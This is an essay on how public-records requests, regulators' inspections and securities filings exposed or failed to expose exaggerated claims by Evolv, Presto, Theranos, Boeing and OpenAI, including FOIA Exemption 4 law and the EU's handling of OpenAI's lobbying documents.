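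NCS4 told IPVM that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback, that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments, and that it had not edited individual ratings. It also said its reports were "not research output or a validation of capabilities" because the exercises lacked the necessary controls. That caveat is fair for the private figures, but it applies equally to the 2.84 that Evolv was advertising as validation.

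Evolv said that it had never asked for changes to the scores, which is hard to reconcile with Loof's email. It did not dispute the private report's conclusions. Its main defence was that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint", and that security professionals could read them under a non-disclosure agreement. This defence has some merit, and BBC News chose not to name the knives that got through. But Evolv could have kept secret which weapons its scanner could not detect without advertising that it could detect them all.

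It is also unclear whether customers knew. WCNC Charlotte reported that the school district in Columbus had bought scanners without receiving the private report. The district in Charlotte, North Carolina, which had spent about $16.5 million, would not say when it learned of the results. It did say that Evolv had explained the system's limitations, and in an email the district's chief operating officer praised the company's openness.

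### How IPVM obtained the documents

IPVM tests security equipment, but Evolv had refused to let it test the scanner. NCS4 acknowledged in the public version of its report that a fuller one existed, and IPVM had not seen NCS4 hold back results before. IPVM asked the university for the full report and all of NCS4's correspondence with Evolv.

The university refused to release the report. Healy told The Capitol Forum that when the university sent the correspondence, it accidentally included documents it had meant to withhold. The full report was among them. IPVM shared the documents with the BBC, and both published in the autumn of 2022. The American Civil Liberties Union defended IPVM against legal threats. The university later refused NBC 5 Chicago's repeated requests for the same report, which was already online.

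The records request was therefore only partly responsible for the disclosure. It opened correspondence between a company and a public body, but the detection rates came out through a clerical error, much as the most famous line of the Tesla memo apparently did. The request was possible only because Evolv had used a public university for its test rather than a private laboratory.

### Utica and the New York subway

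The school district in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in 2022. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023) reports that a student carried a large knife past one of the scanners that October and stabbed another student. The superintendent, Brian Nolan, said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives".

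Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its homepage to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones", but told WCNC Charlotte that this was not a response to criticism. It did not answer the BBC's questions about the stabbing and instead pointed to a blog post in which George wrote that the company's marketing was "intentionally not specific". However, "Weapons-Free Zones" was quite a specific promise, and Utica was one place where Evolv did not keep it.

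New York City later tried the scanners in its subway for 30 days, starting in July 2024. Mayor Eric Adams had promised to publish the results, and called the trial "very impressive" when it ended. The police released figures only in October, after repeated press enquiries (not formal records requests) from City & State (2024), a local politics publication. In 2,749 scans at 20 stations, the police had recovered 12 knives and no guns, with 118 false alarms.

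That is a false-alarm rate of about 4%. But if an alarm led to each of the 12 knives, only about one alarm in eleven was correct. The figures also don't measure how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody knows how many people carried one through. The testers in Columbus did know, so their 24 walk-throughs are better evidence about detection than the subway's thousands of scans.

Finding no guns is weak evidence against the scanner, since there may have been none to find. Riders could also refuse to be searched, and anyone carrying a gun had reason to. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* noted that the four-sentence police statement omitted how many riders refused, how long each screening took and how many officers were needed. Without the screening times and staffing numbers, the trial provides little evidence about Evolv's claims of speed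 and lower labour costs. Evolv did not return requests for comment on the results, but its chief executive had earlier warned against using the scanners in subways.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices. IPVM had publicly called on the FTC to investigate Evolv by October 2023. The commission filed a complaint and a proposed settlement together on 26 November 2024.

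In its first count, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanner detected all weapons, ignored harmless belongings, and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. After the Utica stabbing, officials raised the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

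The second count alleged that Evolv had advertised the NCS4 test as independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. IPVM had reported all three facts two years earlier. The FTC can demand documents directly from a company, so it may not have needed IPVM's copies. Even so, released records seem more closely linked to enforcement here than in California, where the charges against Tesla relied on text from the company's website.

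A federal magistrate judge signed the settlement on 5 December. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv can make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The cancellation option excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or ordered extra ones after more than 45 days of use, presumably because they had already had a chance to see the product's limits.

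All five commissioners voted for the case, but they disagreed about the remedy. Holyoak (2024) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had no power to give schools a right to cancel. Ferguson thought it barely did. Evolv paid no fine, and it said in a statement carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* that only "a limited number" of its school customers could cancel.

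Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It told NBC 5 Chicago that it disagreed with them, that the case was about "historical marketing materials", and that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. The last claim is generous to Evolv, because the FTC alleged that detection was unreliable at average settings, though it never had to prove this at a trial.

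Many customers were apparently satisfied anyway. Hunterbrook Media's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* used emails and surveys from public-records requests to argue that schools were keeping the scanners. Hunterbrook has links to investors, so its conclusions about a listed company call for some care. But the Charlotte district had reported that the number of guns found on its campuses fell from 31 in one school year to three in part of the next. The scanners might deter people from bringing guns even if they miss many knives, although the fall could also mean that some guns went unnoticed.

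Investors sued Evolv in March 2024, alleging that it had misled them. The case settled for $15 million, and the settlement was open for claims in 2026, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. The money goes to people who bought the shares, not to the schools, which got only a chance to stop paying Evolv.

### What Presto told investors

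Presto made tablets for paying at restaurant tables before it turned to AI. Its assistant, Presto Voice, was supposed to talk with drivers at the speaker and send their orders to the kitchen. In September 2022 the company listed on the Nasdaq by merging with a shell company, and the accompanying share sale raised about $55.5 million.

Outsiders know about the product's real performance mostly from Presto's later securities filings and from *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Anyone can read securities filings without a records request.

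In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto said its assistant eliminated human order-taking. In presentations to investors, it gave "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and in January 2023 it also claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95%.

Another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated the technology at that largest customer. Until September 2022, every unit Presto had deployed commercially relied on Hi Auto's technology. Presto nevertheless called it "our technology" and did not adequately disclose how much it depended on Hi Auto.

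Presto's own version, launched that September, could not complete any order without a person. Software turned the driver's speech into text, workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and the system read a confirmation back to the driver. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, could handle some orders alone, but people still had to enter about 70% of all orders.

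Presto could report a non-intervention rate above 95% because it counted only interventions by the restaurant's staff. An order typed by a worker in Manila was a "non-intervention" as long as no one on the restaurant's staff had to help. This is a reasonable measure for a restaurant owner trying to save on wages, but investors naturally took it as a measure of how much the AI could do.

Presto's executives knew that the assistant relied on people. In October 2022, one told colleagues not to use the phrase "automation rate" with customers because it implied there was no supervision. In January 2023, another objected that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

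### Presto's corrections and the SEC's order

Presto corrected its account only after it learned that the SEC was investigating, and it took three filings to do so:

- On 11 October 2023, its annual report disclosed that workers outside the restaurants would "enter, review, validate and correct" orders. It also named Hi Auto as the supplier of the technology at its largest customer.
- On 17 November, a supplement to a share prospectus said that more than 70% of orders needed human help.
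- On 14 December, a further filing explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the advanced version. At the substantial majority of restaurants, which had the original version, the figure was 100%.

The December filing also reported an average non-intervention rate of 85% for Presto's own technology, even under the company's favourable definition. Only some restaurants reached 95%.

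The November figure misled readers by presenting the best version of the product as if it were typical. Even so, it was news to an analyst covering the company's shares, who had not known that people were handling most orders and had thought "non-intervention" meant that no human was involved.

On 14 January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had made materially false and misleading statements, and ordered it not to break the relevant laws again. The securities-law site *TheCorporateCounsel.net* described this as probably the first case against a public company for "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's use of AI (*SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company*, 2025). The SEC imposed no fine after considering Presto's financial condition, cooperation and corrections. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The main provision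 it violated requires only negligence, so the order does not establish that anyone set out to deceive.

Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024, and by December the company no longer had to file public reports. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that investors led by Remus Capital had bought the listed company's assets and moved them into a private company. Outsiders therefore can no longer use securities filings to check how many drive-through orders still need a person.

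### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The Columbus test measured the scanner directly, so its results do not depend on what Evolv's executives believed or chose to admit. It also recorded how often the scanner failed, at a known setting and over a known number of attempts. An official's note of a meeting could at most have recorded Evolv admitting that the scanner had some trouble detecting knives.

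Evolv helped choose the test's criteria, which makes the scanner's poor results on knives more convincing and its good results less so. The test also covered only one version of the scanner at one event, and Evolv says it has improved the product since.

A test like this might have missed Presto's problem. Someone ordering at the speaker could have found that orders were usually right without learning that a person on another continent had typed them in. Presto could disclose this in its filings because it knew how its system worked at every restaurant. The filings also gave separate figures for the two versions, a distinction that a note-taker could easily have lost.

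Legal liability alone does not make a filing trustworthy. Presto was already legally liable for its statements when it told investors that it had eliminated human order-taking. The SEC found that the company had no established process for checking its regular filings and that nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. The later filings deserve more trust because they damaged Presto's sales pitch, gave specific figures, and came while the SEC could check them. The SEC's findings then matched them.

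Internal or private correspondence is the best evidence of what executives knew when they made their public claims. The detection rates and filings don't show this. At Evolv, the emails show that senior staff had seen the poor knife results months before the company dropped "Weapons-Free Zones", but not that George had read them. The Presto executives' messages became public because the SEC quoted them in its order. A request for notes of the company's meetings with officials would probably never have uncovered them.

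## Theranos and Boeing: an inspection report released, a technical file withheld

Outsiders had trouble checking the claims of Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, and the aircraft maker Boeing, just as they do with AI developers. In both cases a federal regulator held records that could have helped. The public eventually read most of what inspectors found at Theranos, but never saw most of the technical file behind the return to service of Boeing's 737 MAX. Government inspectors wrote the Theranos findings, while Boeing wrote most of the 737 MAX file, and under US law who wrote a record often determines whether the public can read it.

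### The inspections of Theranos

Theranos promised to run hundreds of tests on a single drop of blood from a fingertip. CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reports that a judge later called this promise a "mirage". Investors valued the company at $9 billion. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal questioned whether its technology was accurate.

On 27 October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published two forms listing what its inspectors had observed at Theranos that summer. *FDA Details Theranos Deficiencies in Two Form 483s* (Brennan, 2015) reports 14 observations, nine of them from the company's laboratory in Newark, California. The inspectors wrote that Theranos was shipping its blood-collection tube, an "uncleared medical device", between states.

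The other form, FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015), covers the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Theranos had not validated a design "under actual or simulated use conditions". It had used a hazard analysis in early 2014 but approved it only on 26 August 2015, the second day of the inspection. The FDA blacked out so much text that a blank often follows the word "Specifically". Readers could see that Theranos had skipped steps a device maker should take, but not how accurate its tests were.

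The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees medical laboratories, had better evidence on accuracy from its own inspection of the Newark laboratory, finished in December 2015. Its inspectors looked at quality-control checks, in which a laboratory tests a sample whose correct result it already knows. If the machine's result falls outside a set range, the laboratory should find out why before it reports patients' results.

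Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests* reports that 29% of the checks on the Edison, Theranos's own testing device, fell outside the company's range in October 2014. Laboratories commonly set the range so that about 5% of checks fall outside it by chance. KQED's *Report Shows Theranos Blood Tests Fail Even the Company's Standards* reports that a hormone test failed 87% of its checks in one month, and that a test used to help detect prostate cancer failed more than 20%. The inspectors also found that 81 patients had received blood-cell results over six months without adequate quality control, according to *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* (Groden, 2016).

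A failed check does not prove that any particular patient got a wrong result. But these figures are unusually hard for a company to dispute, because the inspectors took them from Theranos's own records and compared them with the company's own standard. John Carreyrou, the Journal reporter who led the coverage, told KQED that Theranos could not dismiss its own data as biased. Theranos replied that it had made mistakes at Newark and had since put every resource into fixing them.

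### How the laboratory report came out

In January 2016, CMS sent Theranos a letter saying that its blood-cell testing put patients in "immediate jeopardy". CMS published the letter but not the inspection report with its findings. When KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, asked for the findings, a spokesperson said they would become "releasable" once CMS had approved the company's plan for correcting the problems. CMS routinely publishes such reports, according to the legal scholar Christopher Morten's *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023), but Theranos invoked trade secrets to try to keep this one confidential.

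That spring CMS released a redacted version of the 121-page report. The Journal had already seen the full text, according to KFF Health News' *CMS Report On Theranos Details Lack Of Quality Control*, so its readers learned more than people who relied on the official copy. The first redactions covered references to the Edison, the device that mattered most. CMS restored those references in a later version with fewer redactions.

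Morten argues that the release helped drive a dangerous device out of use. Independent experts studied the report and judged the Edison too unreliable for a laboratory service. Theranos then voided or revised tens of thousands of test results from 2014 and 2015, and it closed two years later. It is hard to say how much publication contributed. CMS could punish the laboratory whether or not anyone else read the findings, and two Theranos employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, had taken their concerns to CMS and the press.

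The CMS report also became evidence in court. Prosecutors could use it only to show what Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, knew and intended, according to Telecare Aware's *Theranos’ denouement*. Juries convicted Holmes and her business partner, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud. In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million.

### Boeing's file on the 737 MAX

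Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Most of the causes involved MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing added because the plane's larger engines could make it stall in certain manoeuvres. A single faulty sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a false account of this software. The D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) recounts what the company later admitted to prosecutors. Boeing had assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only during a rare high-speed turn. A Boeing employee then realised that it was "running rampant" at ordinary flying speeds, and wrote of having "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing did not correct the account. It reminded the FAA of an agreement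 to leave MCAS out of a report on pilot training, and pilots' manuals did not mention the software. Anyone who had obtained the FAA's notes of its meetings with Boeing would have read a private but false description of MCAS.

The FAA grounded the plane in March 2019 and spent 20 months reviewing Boeing's changes. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, wanted independent engineers to be able to check that review. In October 2019 it asked for records of the software changes, the flaws they addressed and any analysis of the costs and benefits of grounding the plane. It sued in December.

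The FAA found 49,000 pages, but Flyers Rights agreed to narrow its request to the records on which the FAA would base its decision, which cut the total to 9,443 pages. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc et al v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), Boeing reviewed the file and objected to releasing information in 76 documents. The FAA's final Vaughn index listed 108 documents. The agency released five in full and 22 with only the names of junior Boeing staff removed. It redacted 38 more, mainly as confidential business information, and withheld 37 entirely. Flyers Rights said that little was legible in the later releases except cover memos and transmittal letters.

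Six experts declared that they could not assess the plane's safety without the missing material. The FAA had published plain-language descriptions of its safety analysis, but engineers cannot check the calculations from a summary of the conclusions. Almost a year after the plane returned to service, the district judge wrote that she appreciated the group's aim, but that the importance of the records had "no bearing" on whether FOIA required their release.

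### What counts as "confidential"

The FAA relied on exemption (b)(4), usually called Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. For decades, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause them "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

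The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received in food-stamp payments. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the six justices in the majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress passed FOIA. They found that it meant "private" or "secret", and that dictionary definitions did not mention competitive harm.

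An agency therefore has to show first that the owner "customarily and actually" treats the information as private. This depends on that company's own habits. If Boeing keeps its test plans secret, it does not matter that another manufacturer publishes similar ones. Flyers Rights accepted on appeal that Boeing met this condition.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government must also have promised secrecy, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised the shops that it would keep their figures private. The FAA had made similar promises to Boeing. Its internal rules barred staff from releasing a manufacturer's proprietary data without written permission, and an agreement with Boeing had covered the handling of such records since 1982.

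Flyers Rights argued that later public promises had overridden the private ones. The FAA's administrator had told Congress that "transparency, open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring trust, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Both sides agreed that a company cannot expect secrecy after being told explicitly that its information will be disclosed. But the D.C. Circuit held in June 2023 that these remarks were far too general to count, since nobody had committed to releasing the disputed documents. A company can therefore rely on an agency's confidentiality rules even when the agency's officials publicly promise openness.

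The court also let the FAA withhold some of its own writing. Exemption 4 covers only information from outside the government, and Flyers Rights pointed out that the FAA's comments did not come from Boeing. The judges replied that the exemption still applies when an agency's words would reveal what the company told it. Two of the disputed documents, 79 pages of charts with FAA comments on Boeing's work, were withheld in full. Knowing who wrote a document therefore helps predict whether an agency will release it, but the exemption depends on where the information came from.

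### Foreseeable harm and partial release

Congress added the foreseeable-harm condition to FOIA in 2016. It did not apply to the newspaper's much older request, but it now applies even to records that count as "confidential". In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that, under Exemption 4, the harm must be to the submitter's commercial or financial interests.

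The foreseeable-harm condition restores some of what requesters lost in *Argus Leader*, but perhaps not much, because an agency can avoid having to show harm by arguing that the Trade Secrets Act forbids release. Flyers Rights did not raise the condition among its four arguments on appeal, and the D.C. Circuit did not discuss it. Boeing would probably have satisfied it anyway, because the company said competitors would learn its design details, certification methods and testing processes, and the FAA agreed.

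Courts also presume that an agency has released everything it could reasonably separate from the confidential parts, and a requester needs evidence to overcome that presumption. Flyers Rights, which could not read the documents, had none. An FAA official swore that further releases would yield only sentence fragments that were "entirely meaningless" without their context. A Boeing paralegal said even the tables of contents were a "roadmap" to the company's methods. But when FAA specialists disagreed with one of Boeing's objections, Boeing withdrew it and the FAA released the material.

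Theranos's failure rates also came from a company's private records, which these rules seem to protect, but three things probably favoured their release. CMS routinely published its inspection reports, so a laboratory had little reason to expect secrecy. The percentages showed how often the Edison failed but not how to build one. And the competitive-harm test still applied in 2016, under which the D.C. Circuit had said that embarrassing publicity about violations of safety laws did not count as competitive harm. Today Theranos could argue more easily that its quality-control data were confidential, though CMS could still point to its practice of publishing inspection reports.

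### A model evaluation under the same rules

Suppose an AI developer tests whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks and sends a US agency a report on the results. The report gives the model's score (14 of 20 tasks completed) and describes the tasks, the software the model used, and the safeguards the developer plans to add. A researcher who suspects that the developer is describing the model differently in public requests the report under FOIA.

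The report is commercial information, since the company intends to sell access to the model, and the agency got it from outside the government. Whether it is confidential depends on what the company usually publishes. If the model's public documentation includes the score of 14 out of 20, the agency cannot call that score confidential. If the documentation says only that the model "performed well", the score is probably still confidential, even if every rival publishes its own.

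A confidentiality agreement with the agency would strengthen the case for secrecy. A submission form stating that the agency will publish the overall score would probably weaken it, but a minister's or official's speech about open government would not. To show foreseeable harm, the company could plausibly say that competitors would copy its tasks and software. Withholding the score is harder to defend. If the score were low, the company might lose customers who had expected a better model, but it would lose them because an exaggeration had been corrected, not because a rival had gained technical knowledge. Whether that kind of loss is enough to justify secrecy is not settled.

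The researcher should therefore ask specifically for the score, the date and the version of the model. Unlike the fragments in Boeing's file, these make sense on their own, and they are what the researcher needs to identify a capability gap. It would still help to offer evidence that they can be separated from the rest of the file, such as a similar table the company published for an earlier model. Without that evidence, the regulator will probably release only a cover letter and many fully redacted pages.

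A requester would have a stronger case if officials had run the tests themselves. The developer cannot have supplied the agency's result, because it never had it, though the agency could still withhold passages that revealed how the model worked. Officials' notes on the developer's own tests would be more like the FAA's comments on Boeing's work. In either case, the agency could also claim the exemptions for classified records or internal deliberation.

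### Publishing secrets under conditions

Exemption 4 has no public-interest test, so a court can accept that independent experts need a safety record and still let the agency withhold it. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and two colleagues in *Argus Leader*, thought the majority had given companies and agencies too much control. He wrote that a law for examining relations between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it ...". He would have allowed withholding only where release would cause "genuine harm" to a company's economic or business interests, beyond embarrassment.

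Boeing's case is a strong example for critics because the FAA had already believed one false account of MCAS, and the people who wanted to check its second decision could not see the evidence. The best defence of the result is that FOIA has no way to release a document only to safety engineers, so Airbus could also read anything released to Flyers Rights.

To avoid that choice, Morten proposes that regulators publish corporate secrets on their own initiative, subject to conditions. Many lawyers think the Trade Secrets Act forbids this, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that federal law generally forbids it. Morten points out that the Act bans only disclosures "not authorized by law". An agency can authorize disclosure by issuing a formal regulation, if Congress has given it the power to disclose such information. Some agencies,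 including the FTC, lack that power, but Morten argues that the FAA and the federal road-safety regulator have it.

The agency would then decide who may see the secrets and for what purpose. Morten calls this a "bounded garden". Researchers would apply for access, explain their plans and sign an agreement not to use the material commercially or pass it on. The agency could also let them examine data on its own computers without copying it. In Boeing's case, the FAA might show outside engineers enough of the MCAS code to check the company's claims, but not enough to build a competing product.

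There are precedents in Canada, where the health regulator can give researchers confidential business information from drug companies for projects that protect public health. The medical researcher Peter Doshi used this route to obtain unpublished data on the flu drug Tamiflu and on human papillomavirus vaccines. The regulator usually requires a confidentiality agreement, but Doshi got the data without signing one, and a Canadian court upheld his right to publish his analysis.

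The legal argument is still a minority view. *Christopher Morten* (2022), a review on the law blog Written Description, calls it "highly provocative, but ultimately compelling". Morten accepts that the government may owe compensation if it publishes a trade secret after promising to protect it. The FAA's long history of assurances to Boeing could therefore make disclosure expensive, though not necessarily illegal.

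The main practical objection is that companies would share less with regulators. In its fullest version, which Morten attributes to the legal scholar Elizabeth Rowe, a company that saw a regulator publish a competitor's secrets might refuse to hand over its own, hide them from inspectors or demand a guarantee of secrecy first. The majority in *Argus Leader* had a similar concern, and Waymo gave much the same warning when it sued California's DMV.

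Morten replies that regulators rarely have to rely on companies' goodwill. The FAA can refuse to certify a plane until it gets the data, and CMS can send inspectors into a laboratory. Restricted access would also keep the secrets from competitors, the people companies have most reason to hide them from.

The first reply is convincing for aircraft and blood tests, but it does not help an agency that relies on developers to submit AI evaluations voluntarily. A developer could send that agency a shorter report, or skip a test whose result it would not want outsiders to see. Restricting access would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a developer may fear a critical researcher as much as a competitor.

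Confidentiality does not guarantee honesty, however. The FAA had assured Boeing of confidentiality for decades, and Boeing still misled it about MCAS. An agency with the power to require evaluations could also publish the main results as standard practice, as CMS does, and tell developers so before they submit anything. This would be much simpler than setting up a confidential channel.

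## OpenAI's papers and meetings with the European Commission

Boeing's file on the 737 MAX contained a lot of engineering detail, and the public saw little of it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been more open about its dealings with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. But the documents it has released are mostly about how the EU should regulate AI models, with very little about what the models can do.

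### The 2022 white paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper about the EU's draft AI Act to officials at the Commission and at the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. TIME magazine used FOI requests to obtain the paper and official records of two meetings from the Commission. Perrigo (2023) reported on the documents in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* on 20 June 2023, and TIME published the whole paper beside the article. The published copy has a Commission registration stamp from 11 May 2023, so officials may have logged the paper only when people began asking for records about OpenAI.

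The draft Act set strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including traceability and human oversight. In its white paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself" but had capabilities that people could put to high-risk uses. The company listed summarising, classifying, translating and answering questions among the model's abilities. It said it gave extra scrutiny to proposed uses in fields such as law, medicine and finance. For example, it would not support an employer using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might let the employer use the model to draft a job advertisement for a person to check.

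The paper contains no test scores or error rates. OpenAI acknowledged that people could mistake the output of GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, for human work. But in the paper's boldest factual claim, it wrote that it believed the output "does not mislead people" with its current safeguards. It supported this claim only by describing the safeguards, such as a rule that developers must not mislead users about whether they are dealing with an AI.

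OpenAI asked for four main changes to the draft:

- One clause exempted providers of general-purpose models that banned high-risk uses, but another removed the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI wanted to exempt any provider that banned high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
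- A European Parliament draft classed a system as high-risk if its text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's rules about labelling AI content.
- A provider that substantially modified a high-risk system would need a new official assessment. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that made a system safer.
- The draft covered AI in recruitment and education broadly. OpenAI wanted to limit it to systems that make decisions about people, leaving out those that help to write job descriptions or exam questions.

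The first request was well argued, because a company that loses its exemption by discovering how people might misuse its model has a reason not to investigate misuse.

The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted the clause on human-seeming text and exempted systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive.

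### Altman's public calls for regulation

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. In London that month he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the warning. TIME presented the white paper as evidence that OpenAI had privately worked against the kind of rules Altman was requesting in public.

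OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, that it had commented on the draft as it stood then, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. It also said that it had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities.

That reply is partly fair. Altman made these speeches eight months after the company sent the paper, and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the much stronger GPT-4 in between. It is also consistent to want licences for the most powerful systems and lighter rules for GPT-3. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now objected that OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused to let lawmakers turn them into a legal minimum. His objection is a little harsh, since OpenAI's proposed exemption would have made some of those practices a legal condition. But the exemption would have left the company to judge, at least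 at first, which precautions were "reasonable".

The gap between OpenAI's positions was about policy rather than capability. "High-risk" was a legal category based mainly on how people use a system, just as "Level 2" classified Tesla's cars by how the driver was supposed to use them. Neither label measures how well the software works. Both companies had a reason to argue for the category with fewer duties.

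OpenAI told the public much more about capability than it had told the Commission in the white paper. In his Senate testimony, Altman described GPT-4 as more accurate than the company's earlier products. In written answers, Altman (2023) also referred senators to the GPT-4 System Card, a public document with about 17 pages on the company's evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities.

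The System Card also shows that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, a month before OpenAI sent the Commission its white paper about GPT-3, which was already two years old. The white paper did not mention GPT-4, and came closest with a remark that "currently unknown high risk use cases" would emerge as AI advanced. This was not a capability gap, because OpenAI had not yet told the public about GPT-4 either. But anyone who obtained the paper that autumn to learn how capable OpenAI's best model was would have read about GPT-3 instead.

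### What OpenAI said in meetings

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's readout, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission official told Perrigo that the employees had also said they were doing all they could to reduce the risks, but had not explained "what good regulation should look like". OpenAI apparently explained this in the white paper three months later.

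The readout of a meeting on 31 March 2023 comes closer to a capability claim. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and told officials that developers could adjust its instructions so that it "refuses to share" information such as how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already got around such refusals with carefully worded prompts known as jailbreaks.

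OpenAI's statement was true as worded, since developers can train a model to refuse most such requests, but it would have misled officials if nobody mentioned jailbreaks. The passages Perrigo quotes do not show whether anyone did, and a note-taker could easily have left out such a caveat. Evidence that the safeguards could fail was already public.

### The files on AsktheEU

AsktheEU is a website that forwards requests to EU institutions and publishes the replies. On 4 May 2023, Margarida da Silva asked the Commission's digital directorate for its records of the company in *Exchanges with OpenAI*. Two later requests were about meetings with the cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner. Maximilian Henning (2023) asked about one meeting in *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, and Bram Vranken (2023) asked about an earlier one in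 *Meetings on the AI Act*, on behalf of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Da Silva (2025) asked about a meeting with Olivier Guersent, the head of the competition directorate, in *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*.

| OpenAI's meetings | What the requester wanted | What the Commission released |
|---|---|---|
| Digital directorate, 2022 and 2023 | Minutes and all correspondence | Four readouts, a further meeting note, a meeting request and two consultation responses |
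| Vestager's cabinet, 31 March 2023 | All records and correspondence | Minutes and a meeting request, both redacted |
| Vestager's cabinet, 31 May 2023 | All records and correspondence | Minutes, two briefings and two sets of emails, all redacted |
| Guersent, 21 March 2024 | Minutes and all correspondence | Two redacted sets of emails about arranging the meeting |

None of these files has a title that suggests a test report or a technical presentation. Guersent met OpenAI's general counsel, probably to discuss law. The labels on the redacted files do not give the grounds for the redactions, but the EU's access law, Regulation 1049/2001, requires the Commission to state them in the accompanying letter. The digital directorate also sent da Silva a list, similar to a Vaughn index, of the documents and how much of each it was releasing.

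Getting that list took more than six months. The directorate extended its first deadline, missed the new one and then sent many almost identical apologies. In August 2023 it told da Silva that the reply was "about to come". In late September da Silva made a confirmatory application. On 18 October the Commission extended its deadline for answering the application to 10 November, missed the new date and later released the files.

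Vranken's request shows why requesters should check what they receive against what they asked for. The Commission sent unrequested files about OpenAI's meeting of 31 May and omitted the minutes he had requested for the meeting of 31 March. It supplied them after he pointed this out. The same release included a "confidential" and a "non confidential" version of one set of minutes, both redacted. These minutes were probably for a meeting with Google, the only company on Vranken's list without minutes under its own name. Because a meeting can have two official versions of its minutes, a requester who receives one should ask whether there is another.

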